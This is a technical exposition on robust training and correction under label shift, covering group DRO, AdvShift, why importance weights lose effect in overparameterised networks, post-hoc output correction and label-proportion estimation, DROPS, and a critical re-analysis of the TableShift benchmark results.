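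In experiments with both estimators on ImageNet and on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits, the batch-based methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than the direct method. This saving is useful but far below the ratio of 128,000 between the CVaR guarantees in the example. The guarantees describe the worst case, and the direct method probably needed far fewer steps than its guarantee allows because its gradients have no sampling noise.

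All of these experiments used linear models, for which the loss is convex. Levy and colleagues believed their ImageNet run was the largest DRO problem anyone had solved at the time, but it doesn't show that the same savings hold when training a deep network from scratch. The batch method works with any network and only adds the work of sorting B losses at each step, but its guarantee no longer applies when the loss isn't convex.

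Another way to reduce the noise is to use variance-reduction methods, which store the last gradient computed for each example and use it to correct new ones. A linear model with one output needs to store only one number per example, because each gradient is a multiple of the example's input. A neural network has to store full gradients, which would take 16 TB for four million examples and a million parameters. Other versions store a single average gradient and recompute it with occasional full passes over the data, which saves memory but brings back some of the computation that the direct method requires.

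### Group DRO with many groups

In group DRO, updating even 10,000 group weights takes a tiny fraction of the time of one backward pass. If several machines share the training, they also have to exchange one loss per group, which is little data compared with the millions of gradient entries they already exchange.

The limit is how many examples the program needs to measure every class's loss. With 1,000 equally common classes, it must draw about 7,500 random examples on average before each class appears at least once, and even then many of the class losses rest on only a few images. A forward pass over the whole training set gives the exact loss for every class. Running one each epoch adds about a third to the training computation, while using a random tenth of the images adds about 3%. With 1,280 images per class, a tenth still leaves about 128, which is enough for a fairly stable estimate.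 A one-dimensional search then finds the worst-case class weights within the KL limit. These weights would be up to an epoch old, which may be acceptable late in training but is probably too old at the start, when the losses change quickly.

Theory is still far from explaining how group DRO behaves in large networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies how to train a single neuron with squared loss on samples from K groups, whose labels may contain arbitrary noise, so that it does well under the most difficult reweighting of the groups. The convex guarantees don't cover even this small problem, because a neuron's output is generally not a linear function of its parameters. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet has millions of such parameters and 1,000 classes, so for now practitioners have to choose the batch size and update speed by experiment.

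## When reweighting has little effect, and correction after training

A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly. This is a problem for training against a label adversary, because the class weights depend only on training losses. Suppose three classes have training losses of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, but the third has an error of 40% on new images. Even if the adversary can choose any mix of classes, the worst average loss is 0.004, so there is almost nothing left for training to reduce. With η = 1, an AdvShift update inside the KL ball multiplies the three weights by 1.001, 1.002 and 1.004, which hardly changes them.

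Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network still made training errors that the adversary could act on, although the gains were smaller on validation images than on training images. Networks make fewer such errors when they are trained on smaller datasets or for longer.

### Why the weights fade

A tiny example shows what happens to class weights when a model can fit all its data. Put one car at x = −1 and one pedestrian at x = 1, and let the model compute a score ax + c that is positive for "pedestrian". The boundary between the two answers is at x = −c/a. If the pedestrian has a weight of 100, the weighted logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is

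100 × log(1 + exp(−(a + c))) + log(1 + exp(−(a − c)))

Once the model classifies both points well, gradient descent with small steps keeps c near ln(100)/2, or 2.3, but a keeps growing because larger scores always reduce the loss. The boundary is at −0.23 when a = 10, somewhat nearer the car, and at −0.12 when a = 20. It approaches 0 as a grows, which is where the unweighted loss also puts it. This is the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points, so it depends on where the points are and not on their weights.

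The gradients shrink exponentially as the scores grow, so the effect of the weights fades very slowly. Going from a = 10 to a = 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching a = 10.

### Evidence from trained networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave like this. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. The weight ratio between the classes ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number, and every network without regularisation had a test accuracy between 80% and 85%.

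The differently weighted models also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% agreement between models trained from different random starting points. The 82% figure uses a majority vote over nine starting points, which removes some noise, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The weights may make no difference here simply because a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the class mix. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels, so that an image that looks like a cat had about a 5% chance of being labelled "dog". If dogs then count more than 19 times as much as cats, the best response to the weights is to call every image a dog. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the flipped labels one by one.

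Training on fewer images of one class made the network predict that class less often, and giving the remaining images of that class more weight did not restore the balance. Weighting helped against simulated label shift early in training, but the benefit wore off as training continued.

The effect of reweighting can take longer to fade than the usual training run lasts. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights.

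Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained these results formally. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO and AdvShift.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to θ. The weights change those multiples but not the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, these steps can reach only one parameter vector that fits every example. Any reweighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same vector as ERM.

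They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed importance weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. For extremely wide networks with squared loss, they prove that the predictions also become nearly the same. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, training converges to the max-margin boundary, provided that no weight tends to zero. AdvShift adds a small constant to its weights to keep them from tending to zero, so the objection applies to AdvShift too.

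These theorems describe training that continues indefinitely, and the results for neural networks also assume almost unlimited width. They give good reason to doubt that weights will help a network that fits its training data perfectly, but they don't show that weights are useless in a training run of ordinary length.

### Strong regularisation

One response is to stop the network from fitting every training example. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of θ to the loss, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the hardest examples. Sagawa and colleagues compared both with standard training, using groups that combine a label with another attribute, such as the background in a photo of a bird. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table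 gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, the models correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and group DRO had no advantage on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than ERM in this setting, but they report a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds, so it can evidently sometimes help even when both models fit the training data.

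Regularisation alone made ERM much worse on the rare groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. When a model can't fit all the training data, ERM leaves errors where they raise the average loss least. Group DRO can then change which groups have the errors. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only about one to three percentage points below ERM's.

The penalties had to be very strong, 1,000 times the usual value on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. Zhai and colleagues argue that weak penalties do little. They prove that a wide network trained to a loss below ε differs from the ERM solution by at most O(√ε). The type of regularisation also matters. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of class weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't penalise large scores, did not.

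That makes the L2 penalty an awkward second control on the weights. A doctor's judgement that missed cases are ten times as serious as false alarms doesn't determine the right penalty or stopping time, so one has to choose them using labelled validation data with enough examples of the rare classes.

Even with regularisation, small groups can generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, the smallest group has only 56 training images. Under the strong penalty, its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is tuned. This directs training towards small groups before their errors show up in the training loss.

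### Recent results on when weights help

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights can matter early in training but not late. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but it needed 183 steps to tell the two rare ones apart. With weights, it could tell all four apart by step 70.

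In a simplified mathematical model, ordinary training takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, where R is the ratio between common and rare class sizes. For R = 100, this is ten times as long. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency reduces it to about 1.3 times. The weights change the relative timing of learning, but both versions end with the same predictions on the training data.

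Retraining only the last layer of a network is another case where weights keep their effect. If there are more examples than inputs to that layer, it usually can't fit them all. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out the weight that equalises the errors of two bell-shaped classes under squared loss. With a rare class of share π and d features per n retraining examples, the weight on the rare class should be

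ρ = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ), with δ = d/n

For a class with a 20% share, the usual weight is 4. With 512 features and 2,560 examples, δ is 0.2 and the formula gives a weight of 7. With 1,280 examples, δ is 0.4 and no finite weight equalises the errors. On celebrity photographs, the best weight also rose when fewer images were available for retraining.

Fixed weights can also reduce accuracy. In *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-100. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, ERM reached 36.8% accuracy and weighting by inverse class frequency reached 25.3%. Their method, which changes the weights during training, reached 43.1%.

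This improvement is not evidence for giving hard classes more weight, as AdvShift does. In this method, the weight of a class is the average class loss divided by that class's own loss, apart from an optional term that keeps the weight near a preset value. Class losses of 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 2.33, 1.17 and 0.58, so the hardest class gets the least weight. The stated aim is to equalise the class losses, but the formula equalises the weighted losses. A second factor raises the weight of classes that appear in few batches.

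Example weights can still work in practice. Jo and colleagues compute a weight for each example before training by comparing the training set with a small validation set in which rare groups have a larger share. A single ordinary training run with these weights gave higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods. The weights decrease exponentially with a mismatch score, so some may be close to zero. In a run of limited length, giving examples such small weights is almost the same as removing them, and removing examples was the only change that mattered in the cat and dog experiment.

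### Losses that keep the preference

Class weights lose their effect as scores grow because they act like a constant shift in the score. For a large score z, the logistic loss is close to exp(−z), so multiplying the loss by 100 is about the same as subtracting 4.6 from z. To have a lasting effect, a weight must multiply the score instead.

Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, do this with a temperature for each class. The loss becomes exp(−f × z), with a smaller f for rare classes, so the model needs a larger score on a rare example to get the same loss. They suggest making f proportional to the square root of the class size. A class with a hundredth as many examples then needs a score ten times as large. In the example with one car and one pedestrian, this would put the boundary at −0.82, and further training would not move it back.

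They tested the method with a ResNet-32 after reducing half the classes to a tenth or a hundredth of their size. The table gives test accuracy on the worst class.

| | CIFAR-10, 1:10 | CIFAR-10, 1:100 | Fashion-MNIST, 1:10 | Fashion-MNIST, 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.3% | 21.5% | 69.9% | 27.7% |
| Class weights | 71.3% | 33.2% | 73.2% | 59.8% |
| Class temperatures | 72.7% | 57.2% | 79.0% | 64.7% |

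Temperatures did best in every case, but ordinary weights also helped and achieved most of the gain on CIFAR-10 at 1:10 and on Fashion-MNIST at 1:100. Training length may explain why the weights helped, since Lu and colleagues point out that an earlier success with weighting came after only 300 epochs.

Worst-class accuracy depends heavily on how the temperatures are applied. On CIFAR-10 at 1:100, multiplying each class's score by that class's temperature gives a worst-class accuracy of 57.2%, while multiplying all of an example's scores by the temperature of its true class gives only 25.9%.

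Another option is a loss that falls more slowly. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that shrink like 1/z^α for large scores z. Multiplying such a loss by a weight has the same effect as rescaling z, so the weight continues to affect the boundary. In the two-point example, a weight of 100 with α = 1 leaves the boundary permanently at about −0.65.

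### Correcting the outputs

One can also train the network in the ordinary way and adjust its answers afterwards. The formula follows from two uses of Bayes' rule. For the target distribution,

q(y|x) = q(y) × q(x|y) / q(x)

Under label shift, q(x|y) equals p(x|y), which is p(y|x) × p(x)/p(y). Substituting this gives

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × (q(y)/p(y)) × (p(x)/q(x))

The last factor is the same for every class, so one can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1.

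This correction raised the chance of disease after a positive test from 50% to 86% during the outbreak, matching a direct count of patients.

For a neural network, the correction adds log(q(y)/p(y)) to the score of each class. This takes no retraining, and a new class mix changes only the constants added to the scores.

The correction requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that when the model gives a class a 70% probability, that class is correct about 70% of the time. A network that has fitted all its training data is often far too confident. Correcting for a change from 10% to 50% pedestrians adds only 2.2 to the difference between the two scores, so if the scores differ by more than 10 for nearly every image, almost no answers change. Overfitting can therefore weaken output correction as well as reweighting, but output correction is easier to repair, commonly by dividing all the scores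 by one number chosen on held-out labelled data.

### Estimating the new label proportions

The new proportions are usually unknown, but under label shift one can estimate them from unlabelled inputs. Black-box shift estimation, the method of *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, uses the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each answer for each true class. Classifier A from the street camera calls 2% of cars and 60% of pedestrians "pedestrian". If it calls 31% of the objects on a new street "pedestrian", the proportions must satisfy

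0.98 × q(car) + 0.40 × q(pedestrian) = 0.69

0.02 × q(car) + 0.60 × q(pedestrian) = 0.31

The solution is 50% of each. With more classes, there is one equation per class, and inverting the matrix solves them. The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities because the matrix accounts for the classifier's mistakes.

The method needs a classifier that distinguishes the classes. With 1,000 new images, the standard error here is 2.5 percentage points. If the classifier called 40% of cars and 50% of pedestrians "pedestrian", the standard error would be about six times as large. The method can also give impossible estimates. If classifier A called only 1% of the new objects "pedestrian", the equations would give a pedestrian share of −1.7%, which one would have to replace with zero.

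The main alternative is expectation maximisation, which Saerens and colleagues used for this purpose in 2002. It starts with the training proportions, corrects the model's probability for each new input, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate, then repeats. On the same street, the estimated share of pedestrians starts at 10%, rises to 27%, 37%, 43% and 46%, and eventually settles at 50%.

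This method can use the classifier's full probabilities instead of only its final answers. An image at 51% and one at 99% then provide different evidence, which makes the estimates more precise if the probabilities are right. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier comparison found expectation maximisation much better than black-box estimation, provided that the classifier was calibrated. On chest X-rays, the paper's own method did worse without calibration, and its results varied more. It also fell much further behind a version that was given the true proportions, so calibration seems to matter mainly for estimating them.

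Sun and colleagues estimate the proportion of each combination of a label and an attribute, such as disease and sex. They add made-up counts to every combination so that a small sample doesn't produce extreme estimates.

Their benchmark results show that adapting to a target is a different goal from protecting the worst group. On Waterbirds, the adapted model's lowest group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 88.0% for group DRO. On CelebA, it was 51.3%, compared with 87.4% for group DRO and 80.8% for ERM. The CelebA accuracy is probably low because the hardest group is also rare in the target data, so a correct estimate of its frequency makes the model less likely to predict it.

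### Updating the correction during use

The share of a clinic's patients who have flu changes all the time, and waiting for a large batch of new patients would delay the correction. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) updates the correction after every input, without labels for any of the new inputs.

They show that a single prediction is enough for an unbiased estimate. For classifier A, the inverted matrix turns the answer "pedestrian" into an estimate of 169% pedestrians and the answer "car" into −3%. Both are impossible as proportions, but they average 50% when 31% of the answers are "pedestrian". One of their methods, Follow The History, averages all past estimates, and another averages only those in a recent window. The third, online gradient descent, uses each estimate to adjust the output correction slightly in the direction that reduces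 the expected error.

A longer window makes the estimate more precise but slower to react. For classifier A on the street with equal shares, the standard error is 8 percentage points over 100 images and 2.5 over 1,000. If the window's length matches a full cycle of the shift, the estimate never changes. For example, a window of exactly one year would give the clinic the yearly average in both winter and summer.

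Wu and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with simulated shifts and on scientific papers whose subjects changed naturally over the years. Gradient descent and Follow The History both matched or beat the best fixed correction chosen in hindsight, and gradient descent was the most accurate on average. The guarantees bound how much worse the methods can do than the best fixed correction, and this bound shrinks roughly like 1/√T over T inputs. The best fixed correction is a weak standard if the label mix varies widely, because no fixed correction then works well throughout.

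### A worst case computed after training

DROPS, the method of Wei and colleagues, combines output correction with the worst-case objective over a KL ball. It leaves the network unchanged and looks for class proportions g that make the scaled outputs, proportional to p(y|x) × g(y)/p(y), robust to every mix in the ball. The search repeats three steps on a labelled validation set:

1. Adjust a multiplier λ, which falls when g is well inside the ball and rises when g is outside it.
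2. Set g(y) proportional to the centre's share of class y times exp(L_y/λ), where L_y is the current validation loss of the class.
3. Scale the outputs with the new g and measure the class losses again.

For example, suppose the training data contains 90% cars, the centre of the ball is equal proportions, and λ is 1. If the validation losses are 0.1 for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians, g is about 31% cars and 69% pedestrians. For an image with a 10% probability of being a pedestrian, that probability then rises to 69%. This lowers the loss on pedestrians and raises it on cars, so the next g will be less extreme.

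The losses come from validation images, so the correction still works when the network has zero training loss. DROPS had the highest accuracy over shifted mixes in the earlier comparison with AdvShift. The next table gives average and worst-class accuracy from the same experiment, for training sets whose largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. LDAM is a training loss that uses larger margins for rare classes.

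| | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: worst class | CIFAR-100: average | CIFAR-100: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvShift | 69.4% | 44.7% | 38.4% | 2.1% |
| LDAM | 68.8% | 36.0% | 38.4% | 0.3% |
| Logit adjustment during training | 77.5% | 61.2% | 43.0% | 1.9% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 77.9% | 63.2% | 43.7% | 3.4% |
| DROPS | 80.2% | 71.6% | 43.2% | 8.6% |

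DROPS improved accuracy on the worst class with no loss in average accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with only a small loss on CIFAR-100 compared with ordinary logit adjustment. But the comparison favours DROPS in that it fitted its scaling factors to the validation images, while the other methods used them only to choose settings. The validation set was a tenth of the original, balanced training data, so on CIFAR-10 it had about 500 images of each class, while the rarest training class had about 50. Someone with 500 extra labelled images of a rare class might do better to train on most of them.

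Scaling outputs is also limited because, with two classes, it moves the threshold but leaves the images in the same order, however much validation data is available. If the network ranks a waterbird on land below many landbirds, no threshold separates it from them. On Waterbirds, DROPS raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 77.1%, while group DRO reached 89.9%. Retraining the last layer on balanced validation data gave 92.0%, and adding DROPS did not improve on that.

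### One robust model or repeated correction

All these methods assume that p(x|y) stays fixed. Beyond that, they need different data and different conditions.

| Method | Data needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AdvShift | Labelled training data | The network must not fit all of it |
| Correction for a known mix | The new label proportions | Calibrated probabilities |
| Black-box shift estimation | Labelled held-out data and unlabelled target inputs | A classifier that distinguishes the classes |
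| Expectation maximisation | Unlabelled target inputs | Calibrated probabilities |
| Online correction | Labelled held-out data and a stream of target inputs | A mix that changes slowly enough to track |
| DROPS | Labelled validation data | A sensible range of mixes and calibrated probabilities |

When target inputs are plentiful and the label mix is fairly stable, it is usually better to estimate the mix and correct the model for it than to train a model to guard against a range of mixes. A robust model always gives up some accuracy on the ordinary mix, while a corrected model adapts to the mix that occurs.

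A single robust model is preferable when decisions have to be made before the base rate can be estimated accurately. Suppose a clinic sees 20 patients a week and uses the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. If the base rate is 40%, an estimate from one week's results has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing the error to about 2 points would take 1,000 patients, or almost a year, and the outbreak may be over by then. A fixed model is also easier to test and approve in advance.

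Repeated correction can increase errors when the classifier's error rates change but the label shares don't. Suppose a new camera makes classifier A label 10% of cars "pedestrian" instead of 2%, while the true share of pedestrians stays at 10%. Black-box estimation would put that share at 22%, and the correction would multiply the odds of "pedestrian" by 2.6, causing even more false alarms. The new camera would also make a robust model less accurate, but that model is fixed, so no later correction would add to its errors.

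The clinic could also combine the two approaches, since DROPS accepts any centre for its ball. It could centre the ball on the estimated 40% and set the radius from the uncertainty of the estimate. Covering two standard errors on either side, from about 12% to 68%, takes a KL radius of about 0.19, and the clinic could reduce the radius as more patients arrive.

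## Tests on real shifts in tabular data

Most of the tests described so far changed the class mix by resampling or reweighting existing data. Real changes rarely affect the class mix alone, so a method that works under simulated label shift may not help in practice. The TableShift benchmark (Gardner et al., 2023) compares AdvShift and label group DRO with other methods on 15 real shifts. Neither did better than ordinary training on average, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence against them than they look.

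### How TableShift works

Each task divides a dataset into domains and holds out one or more of them for testing. One task is to predict whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The models train on patients admitted by 20 routes, such as a doctor's referral, and are tested on patients who came through the emergency room. Another task is to predict diabetes from a health survey, with models trained on white respondents and tested on all others. The models get no data from the test domains during training, so they can't estimate the label proportions there and correct for them.

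The 19 methods include a plain neural network trained with ERM, three kinds of gradient-boosted trees, example-level DRO, group DRO over domains, and the two label methods. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees and are the usual first choice for tabular data. Each DRO method trains the same type of network as the plain one. Gardner and colleagues ran 100 tuning trials for each method and task, and kept the model with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domain.

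They included only tasks on which well-tuned trees became less accurate in the target. Where there was no obvious way to divide the data, they tried several splits and picked the one with the largest drop. On the Sepsis task, testing on a different hospital caused no drop, so they split the patients by time spent in intensive care. This is a sensible way to build a hard benchmark, but it means the 15 shift gaps are not typical of those seen in new hospitals or regions in general.

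### The two label methods against a plain network

Across tasks and methods, the size of the shift gap correlated with the change in label proportions (about 0.7). Despite this, Gardner and colleagues found that label-shift methods did not close the gap and often lowered accuracy in both the training and target domains.

AdvShift's higher average target accuracy in their summary table, 79.2% against 77.4% for the plain network, does not contradict this, because the two averages cover different tasks. AdvShift's average omits ASSISTments, one of two tasks that Gardner and colleagues skipped for AdvShift because of the computation required. Every method they ran on ASSISTments scored between 55% and 60% in the target, and including that task lowers the plain network's average by two points. The next table uses only the nine tasks that all these methods share. Its last row shows the result of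 always predicting the most common label in the training domain.

| | Training domain | Target | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 85.3% | 81.8% | −3.5 |
| Plain network | 83.5% | 79.5% | −4.0 |
| Example-level DRO | 83.3% | 79.4% | −3.9 |
| AdvShift | 83.4% | 79.2% | −4.2 |
| Group DRO over domains | 83.2% | 79.1% | −4.1 |
| Label group DRO | 81.8% | 78.0% | −3.8 |
| Constant prediction | 78.9% | 72.5% | −6.4 |

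On the same tasks, AdvShift loses its apparent advantage and is 0.4 points behind the plain network. More than half of that gap comes from College Scorecard, where the models predict which colleges have low graduation rates. The target test set for that task has only 1,352 rows, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points. The results are best read as a tie between AdvShift and the plain network.

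Label group DRO did worse, mostly because of two tasks. When predicting who receives food stamps, it was 75.2% accurate on the target data, compared with 81.5% for the plain network and 78.0% for always answering "no". On the Unemployment task, it was also less accurate than always answering "no". It may have identified more of the recipients and unemployed people in exchange, but the benchmark results don't include accuracy by class.

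The choice of model made more difference than any of the robust objectives. CatBoost was over two points more accurate on the target domain than the plain network. Gardner and colleagues also tried group DRO over domains with three stronger networks on five tasks, and found little or no evidence that it reduced the gap.

### Scores that a constant answer would get

The HELOC task is to predict whether people will repay a line of credit secured on their home, and an outside estimate of credit risk separates the domains. The share of positive labels rises from 25.5% in the training domain to 56.9% in the target. Both label methods are 74.5% accurate in the training domain and 43.1% in the target. These accuracies equal the shares of negative labels, so both models almost certainly predict the negative label for everyone.

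The same thing happens on several other tasks. Each cell of the next table gives accuracy in the training domain, then in the target.

| | Always "no" | AdvShift | Label group DRO | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 74.5%, 43.1% | 74.5%, 43.1% | 74.5%, 43.1% | 73.4%, 53.8% |
| Childhood Lead | 97.1%, 92.0% | 97.1%, 92.0% | 97.1%, 92.0% | 97.1%, 92.0% |
| Sepsis | 98.8%, 92.5% | 98.8%, 92.5% | 98.8%, 92.5% | 98.8%, 92.5% |
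| Hospital deaths after intensive care | 91.5%, 87.6% | 91.5%, 87.6% | 91.5%, 87.6% | 91.2%, 87.7% |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 60.2%, 54.4% | 60.2%, 54.4% | 59.0%, 54.2% | 59.9%, 54.4% |
| Public Health Insurance | 77.6%, 36.4% | not run | 77.6%, 36.4% | 80.8%, 61.2% |

AdvShift has the same score as a constant answer on five of its 13 tasks, and label group DRO does on five of its 15. A model that varies its answers could also get this score if it gained as many right answers as wrong ones, but this is unlikely to happen on two test sets at once. On Childhood Lead, where the models predict which children have high blood lead levels, all 12 methods that ran have the same score as a constant "no", so the task can't be used to tell which method is more robust.

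On HELOC, always answering "yes" would have been 56.9% accurate in the target. Only CatBoost did better, with 58.2%.

A constant prediction is a strange result for label group DRO, because it gets every example of one class wrong and the method is meant to protect the worst class. One possible explanation is that the method trains on cross-entropy. A network that gives every example a 49% probability of being positive has losses of 0.71 on positives and 0.67 on negatives. The objective favors nearly equal losses like these when the inputs are uninformative, yet the network always predicts the negative class. The other likely explanation is how Gardner and colleagues chose between trials.

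### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Under pure label shift, a fixed classifier keeps its accuracy on each class. Its shift gap is then

change in the share of positives × (accuracy on positives − accuracy on negatives)

A classifier that always answers "no" has 0% accuracy on positives and 100% on negatives, so its overall accuracy falls by exactly as much as the share of positives rises. On HELOC that is 31.4 points. The formula also applies to useful classifiers, such as classifier A on the street camera, which loses accuracy as pedestrians become more common without getting worse at recognising either class.

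Some correlation between label change and shift gap is therefore inevitable. Gardner and colleagues measure label change by the squared difference in base rates. If every model ignored the inputs and gave a constant answer on all 15 tasks, the correlation between this measure and the gap would be 0.97. For the plain network, it is 0.73. Label shift still matters because the lost accuracy is real, but the correlation is poor evidence that label shift harmed the models beyond this inevitable effect, or that a label adversary would fix them.

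According to the formula, label shift alone can't produce a gap larger than the change in base rate. On ASSISTments, the share of correct student answers falls by 25.8 points, but the plain network's accuracy falls by 35.0 points. Sampling error is only about two points, so p(x|y) must have changed as well. Training against changes in label proportions would not have covered that part of the shift.

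Gardner and colleagues also report that training-domain accuracy and label change together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy. That figure is probably too high. For the plain network, an ordinary regression on the same two quantities explains 84%. Leaving out the intercept raises this to 99%, because R² then measures variation around zero instead of around the mean, which makes the fit look good whenever accuracies are well above zero. The published table of label changes also appears to swap the values for Diabetes and Hypertension, which are about 0.002 and 0.033 respectively when calculated from the base rates.

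### Choosing and scoring the models

Training with a label adversary is meant to trade some accuracy on the ordinary class mix for better accuracy on other mixes. Picking the trial with the highest training-domain accuracy works against this. If two trials had produced the two street-camera classifiers, this rule would pick A, even though B does much better when pedestrians are common.

AdvShift behaves almost like ERM when the adversary's step size or radius is very small, so this selection rule favours trials in which the adversary has little effect. AdvShift would therefore probably end up close to the plain network in such a comparison, even if stronger settings had produced more robust models.

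On HELOC, a difference of a few people can lead to choosing the worse model. The training-domain test set has 278 people, and the validation set is the same size. On the test set, a model that always predicts "no" gets three more people right than the plain network does, but in the target domain it is 10.7 percentage points less accurate.

To protect against label shift, one could select models differently, still without target data. One would choose the range of label proportions the model must handle, measure each trial's accuracy on each class in the validation set, and keep the trial with the best worst-case accuracy over that range. If the range went up to 60% positives, a model that always predicts "no" would have a worst-case accuracy of 40% on HELOC and would probably not be selected. TableShift has no results for this selection rule, so it is unclear how AdvShift would have done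 under it.

On one task with a large label change, Hypertension, both label methods did better than the plain network. Positives rise from 40% to 58%, and AdvShift and label group DRO reach 60.1% and 60.4% accuracy in the target, compared with 58.3% for the plain network. With more than 500,000 test rows, sampling error is negligible. However, when Gardner and colleagues repeated the plain network's tuning with other random seeds, its target accuracy changed by more than its confidence interval, so a two-point advantage in a single tuning run is only weak support for the label methods.

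Accuracy is also a questionable measure for several of these tasks. A sepsis model that never predicts sepsis is 92.5% accurate in the target but useless to a doctor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is 50%. Another common measure is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for a constant score and 1 for a perfect ranking.

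Neither measure changes under pure label shift, apart from sampling noise, so a clear drop suggests that p(x|y) has changed. But the ROC-AUC depends only on how the model ranks examples, so it doesn't measure any benefit from moving the threshold between "yes" and "no", which is a large part of what label-shift methods do with two classes. Reporting the error on each class would be more useful, because readers could then work out the overall error for any class mix, or weight missed cases and false alarms by how serious they are.

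### When the relation between input and label changes

Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between shift gaps and changes in p(y|x), but their measure of those changes could hardly have detected one. It compares a network's internal features for inputs from the two domains and doesn't use the target labels. It also had a correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift, mostly because both measures are in the tens of billions on the two intensive-care tasks and far smaller on the others.

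Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used labels from both domains. Their benchmark, WhyShift, contains five datasets from the US census and traffic records, and most of its shifts are between places, such as from California to Puerto Rico. They split each loss of accuracy into one part due to p(x) and another due to p(y|x), by comparing the two domains on a shared mix of inputs:

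s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This mix gives most weight to inputs that are common in both domains. For the two hospitals with different age mixes, 80% of patients are young at the first and 40% at the second, so the shared mix is 64% young and 36% old. Suppose that the risk for old patients also rises from 30% to 50%, while the risk for young ones stays at 5%, and that the model predicts "healthy" for everyone. Its error rises from 10% to 32%:

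| Population | Error | Change | Due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 10.0% | | |
| Shared mix, first hospital's risks | 14.0% | +4.0 | p(x) |
| Shared mix, second hospital's risks | 21.2% | +7.2 | p(y\|x) |
| Second hospital | 32.0% | +10.8 | p(x) |

About a third of the increase is due to changes in p(y|x). The share was usually much larger in WhyShift. Changes in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of the 169 pairs of domains where accuracy fell by more than eight points, although the paper gives this figure as 80% elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suspect that the main cause is missing variables. A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, whereas a census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income.

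This method does not separate label shift from concept shift. Label shift normally changes p(y|x) too, so some of what Liu and colleagues attribute to p(y|x) could be label shift. But a label adversary can change p(y|x) only by multiplying the odds of a class by the same factor for every input.

Real changes often affect some people and not others. Suppose 60% of managers and 20% of other workers have high incomes in one place, but 30% of managers and 20% of other workers do in another. A label adversary could bring managers down to 30% only by cutting everyone's odds of a high income by the same factor, which would leave only 7% of other workers with high incomes. A covariate adversary could change the number of managers, but 60% of them would still have high incomes. The second place is therefore outside both uncertainty sets, however large the radius, and neither method offers a guarantee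 for it.

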